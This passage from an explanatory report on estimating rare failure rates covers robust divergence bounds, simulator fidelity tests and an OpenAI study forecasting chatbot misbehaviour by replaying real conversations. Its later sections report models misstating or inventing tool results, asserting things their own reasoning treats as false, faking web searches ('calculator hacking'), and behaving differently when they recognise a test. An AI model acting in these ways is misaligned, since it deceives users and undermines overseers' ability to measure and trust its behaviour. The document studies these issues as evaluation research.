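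*Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) shows that these limits belong to one family, the Rényi divergences, which have an adjustable order m. Kullback–Leibler corresponds to order 1, chi-square to order 2, and the probability ratio to infinite order. For a fixed limit and small P, the bounds shrink roughly in proportion to P^(1 − 1/m). Higher orders therefore give tighter bounds for rare failures, and Kullback–Leibler for common ones. Birrell and colleagues recommend calculating both and using the lower result.

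A limit on the probability ratio can exclude realistic changes. If the spread of braking is 10% larger than assumed, very hard braking becomes many times more likely, and the ratio has no upper limit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence for this change is only about 0.0097, so a limit of 0.01 allows it. The change raises the failure probability in ordinary driving to 7.9 × 10⁻⁶, but the bound under that limit is 1.6 × 10⁻³, about 200 times higher. The bound is so high because it allows for a change that raises the probability of exactly the scenarios in which the car fails. Weather or traffic wouldn't do that, but attackers on a language model might, since they look for inputs that cause failures.

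For a car, direct testing soon gives a better bound. If the car completed about 1,600 scenarios drawn from the new conditions without failing, we could bound its failure rate in those conditions at 1.9 × 10⁻³ with 95% confidence, regardless of how far the distribution has moved.

### Moving scenarios instead of reweighting them

None of these three limits allows p′ to include a scenario with zero probability under p. If the assumed distribution has no snow, neither does any distribution in the set. The Wasserstein distance avoids this restriction by measuring how far scenarios have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. This requires defining a distance between scenarios, such as the difference in how hard the car in front brakes.

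*Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) shows that the worst-case probability is the original probability of an enlarged failure region:

P′ = Pr(distance to the nearest failure ≤ ε)

The enlargement, ε, is the distance at which moving every scenario within ε of a failure into the failure region uses exactly the allowed average movement, W.

If W is 0.01 standard deviations of braking, the invented car's failure region in ordinary driving expands to start at about 2.55 standard deviations instead of 4.75. The bound on the failure probability is then 0.53%, compared with an original probability of one in a million. If every car in front braked 0.01 standard deviations harder, the average movement would be the same, but the failure probability would rise only to about 1.05 in a million. The bound is much higher because it is calculated for the case where most scenarios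 stay where they are and the few near the limit move a long way.

### Changing only the class shares

Engineers can exclude implausible changes by letting the class shares vary while keeping the mix of scenarios within each class fixed. For example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the city centre's class shares from the suburb's is 0.90 ln(0.90/0.98) + 0.099 ln(0.099/0.0199) + 0.001 ln(0.001/0.0001), or about 0.085.

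The table gives each measure a limit just large enough to include the city centre. The actual failure probability there is 2.1 × 10⁻⁵.

| Measure | Limit | Bound with any change | Bound with only class shares changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio | 10 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Chi-square | 0.33 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.085 | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

With an unrestricted Kullback–Leibler limit, the bound is 1.2%, almost 600 times the actual value. Allowing only the class shares to change reduces it to 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, about ten times the actual value. The restricted bound is also easier to question, because it comes from a particular set of shares in which a person steps out in about 2% of scenarios, and anyone who knows the area can judge whether that is possible.

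Like standardisation, the restricted bound assumes that the failure rate within each class stays the same.

### Intervals for the shares

Engineers may find it more natural to give each share an interval than to choose a divergence. The highest failure probability that the intervals allow is easy to calculate:

1. Set every class to the lower end of its interval.
2. Give the remaining probability to the class with the highest failure rate until it reaches its upper end.
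3. Continue with the next-highest failure rate until the shares add up to one.

Reversing the order gives the lowest failure probability. This works because P is the sum of each share multiplied by its fixed rate, so its highest and lowest values occur at the ends of the intervals. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use their intervals to calculate a distance between distributions, not a failure probability.

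In an example log of 10,000 suburban scenarios, 9,800 are ordinary driving, 199 are on rainy nights and one has a person stepping out. The imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 puts the probability of the last class between 0.01% and 0.03%, so the failure probability lies between 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ and 6.0 × 10⁻⁶. This range reflects only uncertainty about the prior. The exact 95% interval for one encounter in 10,000 scenarios is 0.0003% to 0.056%. With that interval, and with ordinary driving's share adjusted to offset any change, the failure probability could be between 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ and 8.5 × 10⁻⁶.

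Intervals become very wide if engineers know only how often each condition occurs separately. In the earlier example, 5% of scenarios had heavy rain, 20% were in the dark and 15% had dense traffic. These figures alone allow all three to coincide in 0% to 5% of scenarios, compared with 0.15% if they were independent and 0.8% for the evening service. Counting how often even one pair of conditions occurs together can narrow the range. If rain and darkness coincide in 2% of scenarios, all three can coincide in at most 2%.

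With many rare classes, intervals can also be too cautious, because they may allow every rare class to reach its upper limit at once. A bound on the divergence limits the total change, so a large increase in one class leaves less for the others. *Robust Stochastic Optimization with Rare-Event Modeling* (2021) compares the two approaches for planning decisions and proves that, under some conditions, modelling the divergence of rare events makes plans less conservative than using probability bounds alone.

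### Worst-case subpopulations

A limit on the probability ratio can also be interpreted as a minimum subpopulation size. If no scenario is more than c times as likely under p′ as under the original distribution, then p′ could describe a subpopulation that makes up at least 1/c of the original scenarios. For example, a limit of 10 covers every subpopulation that makes up at least a tenth of them.

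*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) bases its evaluation on this idea. An analyst chooses a set of attributes Z, such as age, location or weather, and a minimum group size α, expressed as a share of all cases. The method looks for the worst group of at least that size, including groups defined by combinations of attributes, so the analyst doesn't have to name the groups in advance. Let μ(Z) be the average loss of cases with attributes Z. The result is the mean of μ(Z) over the share α of cases where it is highest, which is the conditional value at risk of μ(Z).

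For the invented car in the suburb, Z could be the class of scenario and μ(Z) its conditional failure rate.

| Minimum size of subpopulation | Worst-case failure probability |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 50% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.01% | 1.0 × 10⁻² |

The choice of attributes affects the result as much as the size does. If Z included every detail of a scenario and fully determined the outcome, the worst 0.01% would contain all the collisions, and the worst-case failure probability would be about 4%.

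Nobody observes μ(Z) directly, because each case shows only one loss. Li and colleagues first train a model to predict the loss from the attributes, then average its predictions over the worst share α of separate data and correct for the model's errors. Their error bounds are proportional to 1/α, so small groups need much more data. Rare failures make this harder still, because a million suburban scenarios would contain about four collisions, too few to learn which combinations of attributes lead to them.

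Their tests used losses that are easier to measure. In data on 4,788 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, they compared four models that predict the right dose. They set the smallest group size at 5%, the share of the least common racial group among patients aged 50 or over. Linear regression did about as well as the more complex models even in the worst 5%, which supports using the simplest model. But for all four models, the loss in the worst 5% was as much as six times the average.

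The other test used satellite images. Four models classified land use in images taken up to 2013 with similar accuracy, 59% to 61%. Li and colleagues report that their measure, calculated only from those images, could identify the model that did best on images from 2016 to 2018. That model, based on the image-and-text system CLIP, had an accuracy of 56% on the later images, compared with 51% to 53% for the others. On the later images from Africa, its accuracy was 38%, compared with 31% to 33%. Choosing by average loss on the earlier images would have picked a different model, which had only 31% accuracy on the later African images. The comparison is encouraging, but it covers only four models and one change over time.

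### Choosing the size of the set

One objection to robust bounds is that they only replace one arbitrary choice with another. Engineers have to defend a Kullback–Leibler limit of 0.01 instead of a share of 0.01% for people stepping out, and few people have an intuition for what that limit means. Lowering the limit to 0.001 would reduce the unrestricted bound for the invented car from 1.9 × 10⁻³ to about 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. Birrell and colleagues accept that the choice of set is a modelling decision and describe each set as a stress test of a particular kind.

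The choice of worst group can also be hard to justify. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), which studied predictions for groups of patients, identifies defining a meaningful worst case as a central challenge. The best achievable performance differs between groups, so a model may do badly on one group because its cases are harder to predict. For example, every car takes longer to stop in heavy rain, so a high collision rate in those conditions doesn't necessarily mean the software is faulty.

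Data can determine the size of the set for part of the uncertainty. Birrell and colleagues fitted a distribution to the lifetimes of 124 batteries, then resampled the data to estimate how far the true distribution might be from the fitted one. For three classes of scenario and a log of n cases, a standard approximation gives a 95% chi-square limit of about 6/n. With 10,000 suburban scenarios, the bound is 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ if only the shares of the three classes change, although the approximation is crude when the log contains a single encounter. Such limits cover sampling error in the old conditions but not a move to another city, which is when a firm is most likely to want a robust bound.

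When a service expands to a new city, the differences between existing services are a better guide to the ratio limit. If no class of scenario became more than ten times as common in any of a firm's past expansions, a limit of 10 has some support, though the next city could be an exception.

Instead of choosing a subpopulation size, engineers can calculate the smallest size at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable. Li and colleagues call this a "certificate of robustness", which measures how much change the system could tolerate. If the highest acceptable failure probability for the invented car were 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, the size would be about 15%. Every subpopulation defined by the three classes and at least that large would then meet the target.

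The same approach works for a single share. If the failure probability must not exceed 10⁻⁵, the suburban car meets that limit as long as people step out in no more than 0.07% of scenarios and any increase in that share reduces only the share of ordinary driving. A log of 10,000 scenarios with at most two such encounters would support the 0.07% limit with 95% confidence. An unrestricted Kullback–Leibler limit would have to be about 3 × 10⁻⁶ to keep the bound below 10⁻⁵, and nobody could show from driving data that the distribution of whole scenarios is that close to the assumed one.

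The objection is therefore convincing against unrestricted divergence limits for rare failures, where the choice of divergence measure and limit largely determines the answer. It is weaker when the set consists of shares that people can observe and dispute. Assuming a single distribution leaves those shares just as uncertain, and the resulting failure probability doesn't show how much it depends on them.

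## Checking predicted failure rates against deployment

After a release, engineers can compare the predicted failure rate with the observed one. The two will rarely match exactly, and the right correction depends on whether the gap comes from chance, a wrong scenario distribution, or a test environment that doesn't behave like the real one.

### Three sources of error

Suppose testers estimate a car's failure rate twice, once in a simulator and once on the road. Zhao and colleagues write the simulated estimate minus the road estimate as a sum:

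(simulated estimate − true simulated rate) + (true simulated rate − true road rate) + (true road rate − road estimate)

The terms that contain an estimate are sampling errors, which shrink as testers add runs. The middle term is the simulator's bias, which stays the same however many simulations they run.

We can split the bias further. Let qᵢ be the share of class i in the simulator and sᵢ the system's failure rate in those simulated scenarios. If pᵢ and rᵢ are the share and the failure rate on the road, the bias is

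[(q₁ − p₁)s₁ + (q₂ − p₂)s₂ + …] + [p₁(s₁ − r₁) + p₂(s₂ − r₂) + …]

The first bracket is the error from a wrong scenario distribution. The second is the error from poor simulator fidelity, which makes the system fail more or less often in the simulated version of a scenario class than in the real one. Testers who know the real share of each class can remove the distribution error with importance weights, but not the fidelity error, because weights change only how much each result counts.

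The two errors can also cancel. Suppose people step out in 0.02% of simulated suburban scenarios, twice the real share, but the simulated pedestrians are easier to see, so the car hits only 0.5% of them instead of 1%. The simulator then gives 3.97 collisions per million scenarios, which matches the true suburban rate. If the firm combines the simulated failure rates with the correct scenario shares for the city centre, it predicts 15.8 collisions per million instead of the correct 20.8.

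### A fidelity test with near misses

Zhao and colleagues propose a test of whether a simulator gives nearly the same failure rate as the road. Testers choose a tolerance ε and a confidence level 1 − α, and the simulator passes if

Pr(|simulated estimate − road estimate| < ε) > 1 − α

In their invented example, the tolerance is 2 percentage points and the confidence level is 95%. The road data are the 17 near misses in 500 scenarios mentioned earlier (3.4%). The simulator produces 45 in 2,000 comparable scenarios (2.25%), so the estimates differ by 1.15 points. Adding the variances of the two estimates and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the difference:

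√(0.034 × 0.966/500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775/2,000) ≈ 0.0088

A normal distribution centred on the observed difference, with a standard deviation of 0.88 points, has 83% of its probability within 2 points of zero, so the simulator fails. The example continues with more simulations and then an improved simulator.

| Stage | Simulated near misses | Difference from the road | Probability of a gap under 2 points |
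|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 45 in 2,000 | 1.15 points | 83% |
| More simulations | 102 in 4,000 | 0.85 points | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 58 in 2,000 | 0.5 points | Just over 95% |

Failing the test doesn't prove that the simulator is bad. The first difference is only about 1.3 standard deviations from zero, so chance could explain it. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios, and extra simulations can't reduce it. Even a perfect simulator with unlimited runs would fail this test about 40% of the time, because the road estimate alone would often be too far off.

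Passing is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If engineers adjust the simulator until it matches the same 500 road scenarios, they may be fitting it to chance features of that sample. In the example, the approved simulator runs 50,000 scenarios and gives a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98% that covers only the simulation's sampling error. If the simulator could be off by as much as the tolerance allows, the road rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 4.8%.

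The predicted and observed failure rates can also match when the failures themselves differ. Zhao and colleagues point out that a simulated failure that never happens on the road may be tolerable, while a real hazard missing from the simulation can be catastrophic. They suggest adapting the test to treat these two kinds of mismatch differently.

### Why the test weakens when failures are rare

If the testers counted collisions instead of near misses, at the invented suburban rate, both estimates would almost certainly be zero, and so would the estimated variance. The simulator would then pass at any tolerance, even if its cars could never collide. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation breaks down when failures are rare, and that testers with a small road sample may then approve an inaccurate simulator.

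A fixed tolerance causes a similar problem. A tolerance of 2 percentage points is too loose for a collision rate of four in a million, because a simulator whose rate was a thousand times too high would still pass. Testers would need to limit the ratio of the two rates instead, and checking a ratio takes many real failures. Suppose a simulator's collision rate is known exactly and is half the true rate. Testers would need about 4.5 million suburban road scenarios, with 18 collisions on average, to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Those scenarios alone would give the collision rate to within about 24%.

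Trust in a simulator of rare failures must therefore rest partly on other evidence, such as the quality of its physical models and of its development. Zhao and colleagues want to combine this evidence with test results in a Bayesian argument, but they leave that for future work. They also recommend repeating the fidelity test after release, as road data accumulate.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

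A chatbot's developer has an advantage over a carmaker, because an earlier model's users have already supplied a large sample of real scenarios. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses them to forecast the behaviour of a new model:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the earlier model and keep each conversation up to that message.
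2. The new model, called the candidate, writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. A language model with fixed instructions for each known kind of misbehaviour labels the answers, and the share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they apply the same instructions to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

In the failure probability formula, the forecast combines the new model's F(x) with the old model's p(x). It needs no importance weights, but it assumes people will have similar conversations with the new model.

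The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four reasoning models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven were harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

The main forecasts were for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. The team registered a first set before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered a final set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The table gives five of the final forecasts, in cases per 100,000 answers.

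| Behaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. This behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit would have caught it before release, according to a retrospective check. That is encouraging, but the check covers only one fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the team concluded that no new type of misbehaviour occurred in more than about one answer in 35,000. This assumes that the audit recognises every new type that appears at least ten times in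 the sample.

### Predicting the direction of change

OpenAI's usual tests include deliberately difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared how well these prompts and the simulation predicted whether a kind of harmful content would become more or less common. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 54%.

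These percentages come from only 13 cases over three releases, of which the simulation predicted 12 correctly and the difficult prompts 7. The simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods disagreed. Three of those cases concerned extremist content, which none of the four models produced on the difficult prompts. The prediction from those prompts was therefore no change each time, which counted as wrong. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

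The difficult prompts are far harder than ordinary use, so the team also had to convert the results on them into a rate. For each category, they fitted a line through the results of the three earlier models. GPT-5.4 gave no bad answers to the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, and the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 answers. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the observed rate was 11.4. The simulation was closer than the line to the observed rate in six of nine categories.

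The team had registered this comparison in advance, but later found a mistake in the estimates from the difficult prompts. Correcting it weakened the simulation's advantage, raising the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable if neither method were better. Because the team made the correction after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat the result as confirmation.

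### No overall gain over the previous rates

A simpler forecast is that each misbehaviour will stay as common as it was in the previous model. The simulation beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4 but scored slightly worse on average (p = 0.66).

From the published rates, we can calculate an error factor for each forecast by dividing the larger of the forecast and observed rates by the smaller. A forecast of half or double the observed rate therefore has an error factor of 2. The geometric mean of the 20 error factors is 1.75 for the simulation and 1.80 for the previous rates. Excluding calculator hacking, the means are 1.53 and 1.75. The simulation was usually a little more accurate, but its very large error on calculator hacking removed most of its advantage.

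OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the work, emphasises behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted these better than the previous rates did in 8 of 11 categories, but did worse in six of the other nine. Selecting categories by how much they changed puts the previous rates at a disadvantage, because using them amounts to forecasting no change, and a developer can't know before release which categories will qualify. However, developers most need to know about large changes, which the previous rates can never predict. The simulation correctly forecast that the rate of invented tool results would triple.

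The method forecast that the rate of calculator hacking would fall sixfold, but it more than tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form. According to OpenAI, the median error factor across all the releases was 1.5, but a developer looking at a single forecast can't tell whether it is one of the rare forecasts with a large error.

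### The environment caused the largest errors

To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues ran a third calculation after the release. They took openings from GPT-5.4's own conversations and had GPT-5.4 answer them again in the simulated environment. Call the resulting rate the rerun. Then

forecast/observed = (forecast/rerun) × (rerun/observed)

The forecast and the rerun use the same model and environment, so the ratio between them shows the effect of using another model's conversations. The rerun and the observed rate use conversations from the same deployment, so their ratio mainly shows the effect of the environment. This is the earlier split between distribution and fidelity, with ratios instead of differences. The errors can partly cancel here too.

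The environment contributed most to the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error factor in any category would have been about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. Reweighting the conversations couldn't have fixed this, because the model behaved differently in the same kinds of conversation.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated answers with a different software pipeline from the one that serves real users, and they say they have since fixed this. If they are right, this is good news, because engineers can improve a pipeline more easily than they can predict what users will ask. It also means a developer can measure part of the problem before a release by simulating the model already in use and comparing the result with its real traffic. But a new model may use tools in ways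 the old one didn't, which this check wouldn't cover.

The result also comes from releases only a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn against applying it to a model with major new abilities, which people might use for quite different conversations. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one release than between successive models. Some of that variation probably came from changes OpenAI made to the model's standing instructions, but it suggests that the latest conversations are the best to replay.

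### Simulating tools

Tools are the hardest part of the environment to copy. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network hundreds of times during one task. Letting an untested model use live systems could cause the harm testers want to forecast, and the files may have changed since the original conversation.

Williams and colleagues instead had a language model simulate the tools' replies on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to a coding agent. A second language model saw the real and simulated continuations of each task in random order and had to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. After the simulator got access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool replies and read-only network services, that rate rose to 49.5%, compared with the 50% expected from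 guessing.

Misbehaviour rates in simulation were also similar to those in real use when GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks. This is better evidence for forecasting than the guessing game, in which GPT-5.4 both invented the replies and judged them. A flaw that GPT-5.4 can't detect could be missed in that game and still affect another model.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Because outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private traffic, Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024. Its creators had offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the conversations.

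| Conversations replayed | Mean error factor |
|---|---|
| Recent OpenAI traffic | 1.75 |
| WildChat | 2.44 |

The means cover the forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They are probably geometric, because the arithmetic mean of the published error factors for GPT-5.4 alone is about 2.6. Both rows include errors from the simulated environment, so the difference between them shows roughly how much using older conversations from other users adds to the error.

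Predictions based on WildChat were correct about which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. That is useful for a first look at a model but too weak to settle a close comparison. It is also unclear whether WildChat would work as well for other companies' models, since all its conversations came from users of OpenAI's models.

Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning, because companies keep it private, and some forms of dishonesty are visible only there. Without the reasoning, the mean error factor for the dishonesty categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.115).

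### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It creates a fidelity error even if every test is worded realistically, because the model may behave differently when it expects no real consequences or thinks someone is checking.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of a certain kind of request in real use, but to only 0.1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of the tests, the measured rate is

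0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 1% ≈ 0.11%

This is about nine times too low. Reweighting the tests to match real use wouldn't help, because the failure rate within the class is wrong. In principle, testers could use only the tests the model didn't recognise, but they can't reliably identify these, and the few that remained might be unusual requests.

Experiments indicate that a model's awareness of being tested can change its behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that harmful covert behaviour became more common when researchers removed this awareness and less common when they added it. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which ran such experiments with OpenAI. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) treats these experiments as direct evidence that awareness affects measured safety.

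Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes models that sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests when the situation seems to have no real consequences. Testers therefore can't correct for awareness by multiplying every measured rate by the same factor.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. Williams and colleagues measured the first two for GPT-5.2, along with any reasoning about how someone might check or grade its work. To measure recognition, they asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each finished conversation came from a test or from real use.

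| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Model mentions being tested for safety | Model reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Traditional evaluations | 98.9% to 100% | 0% to 26.8% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

In the first column, the simulation looks almost the same as real use. The 5.38% are false alarms, many from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Traditional evaluations are easy to recognise, mostly because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions or requests for a file with a standard name.

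Recognition rates near 100% don't prove that the models changed their behaviour in those evaluations. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that the signals inside models that researchers had taken for awareness mainly responded to the format of benchmark questions. In OpenAI's capability tests, such as mathematics problems, the model never mentioned being tested for safety. Most of the 26.8% in the table comes from one large test, in which the model could sabotage a safety evaluation. In eight of the 15 tests behind that figure, the model never mentioned being tested for safety.

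The small difference in the second column may result from a flaw in the simulation. A reply to the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models often start to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly. If these problems are rarer in simulation than in real use, the model has fewer reasons to become suspicious in simulation.

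Other testers try to make designed evaluations more realistic. The UK's AI Security Institute has built a tool that imitates real deployment settings, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Designed tests remain necessary for dangerous situations that ordinary users rarely create.

### What the observed rates leave out

The rates that OpenAI observed after release cover only part of the use of its models. The main study left out business accounts, access through other companies' software, coding agents, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Suppose a misbehaviour occurs in 10 of 100,000 answers in the included traffic and in 50 of 100,000 in the rest. If the two parts are equally large, the overall rate is 30 per 100,000, but a forecast of 10 would match the observed rate exactly.

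Automated graders can also make mistakes without affecting the comparison. As with SCARCE's judge model, any violation they miss is absent from both the forecast and the observed rate, and false alarms raise both. A false alarm on one in 50,000 answers would add 2 cases per 100,000, almost half the observed rate of 4.6 per 100,000 for extremist content. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but grading some categories depends on the model's written reasoning to show what it intends, and future models may reason less openly.

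Each simulation covers a single answer. The earlier answers in the conversation came from the old model, so the method misses problems that build up as a user and the new model respond to each other. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, perhaps because most of the tracked behaviours can occur in one answer.

According to OpenAI, the method can't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about one message in 200,000. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, as the methods for estimating rare outputs do. This still can't reveal a failure that arises only in conversations the old model never had.

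OpenAI also supplied the models, the traffic, the graders and the published results. The team registered its forecasts in advance, which made it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards, and it later corrected two mistakes that had both favoured its own method. But nobody outside the company can repeat the main comparison without access to the private conversations.
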